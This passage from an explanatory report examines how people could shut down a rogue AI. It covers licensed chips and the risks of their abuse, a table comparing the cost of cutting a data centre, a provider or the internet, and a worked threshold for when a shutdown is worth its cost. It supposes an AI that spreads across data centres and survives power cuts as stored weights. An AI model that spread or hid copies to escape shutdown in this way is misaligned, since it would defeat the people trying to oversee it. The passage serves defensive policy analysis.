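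The objection is still good, because somebody who stole the key used to sign licences could keep a rogue AI's chips running, and somebody who disabled the licensing service could stop everyone's chips. Sentry avoids this danger because each owner controls its own system, but that also means nobody can use it to stop the chips of an owner who refuses to act.

A government could also abuse licences by withholding them from a rival country or a company it disliked. The order against Claude Fable 5 suggests that a government might act on weak evidence even when it meant well. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could refuse a licence would reduce this risk, but it would slow an emergency shutdown.

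Many chips already sold could not gain secure licensing hardware through a software update, but this problem would shrink with time. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, two years after a licensing rule took effect, the older chips would provide at most a tenth of the total. That might be too little to train the most advanced models, but it could still run a great many copies of a small model such as Qwen3.6-27B.

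### A lever that people also depend on

AI's dependence on human infrastructure gives people something to cut, but the larger the cut, the more they lose themselves.

| What people cut | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Everything running in the building | Copies in other buildings | An outage for that data centre's customers, which may be short if they have backups elsewhere |
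| One provider | Every copy of its models that the provider controls, in all its data centres | Open-weight models, stolen weights and other providers' models | The loss of those models for everyone who uses them, including companies that build products on them |
| The whole internet | Most long-distance contact between copies, and most further spread | Copies already running, private links and satellites | Disruption to payments, public safety and utilities, and to the search for the AI |

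An invented example shows how much more evidence people would need before making the largest cut. The earlier test of whether a shutdown is worthwhile needs one more term here, because an internet shutdown might not work:

Probability of harm × chance that the shutdown prevents it × size of harm > cost of the shutdown

Suppose an AI might do $1 trillion of damage, and each shutdown lasts a week. Closing one data centre costs $5 million a day, one provider $100 million, and the internet $50 billion, or roughly a sixth of the world's daily economic output. If the AI is still in one data centre and closing it would certainly work, the shutdown is worth its cost once the harm is more than 0.0035% likely. If the AI has spread through one provider's data centres, that threshold rises to 0.07%. If it has spread around the world, and an internet shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the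 threshold is 70%. The calculation leaves out deaths, which could raise or lower these thresholds.

The AI may therefore spread while people wait for stronger evidence, and they would then need even stronger evidence.

A long shutdown is also harder on people than on the AI. A power cut stops a running model, but its weights stay in storage and the model can start again months later. People need water, food and medicine throughout. Keeping the power off would work only if the AI's hardware wore out, or people found and erased the copies, before the shortages became unbearable.

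Infrastructure that works without the internet or AI would make the largest cuts less costly. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care. In the invented example, if such backups reduced the cost of an internet shutdown from $50 billion to $10 billion a day, the required probability would fall from 70% to 14%.
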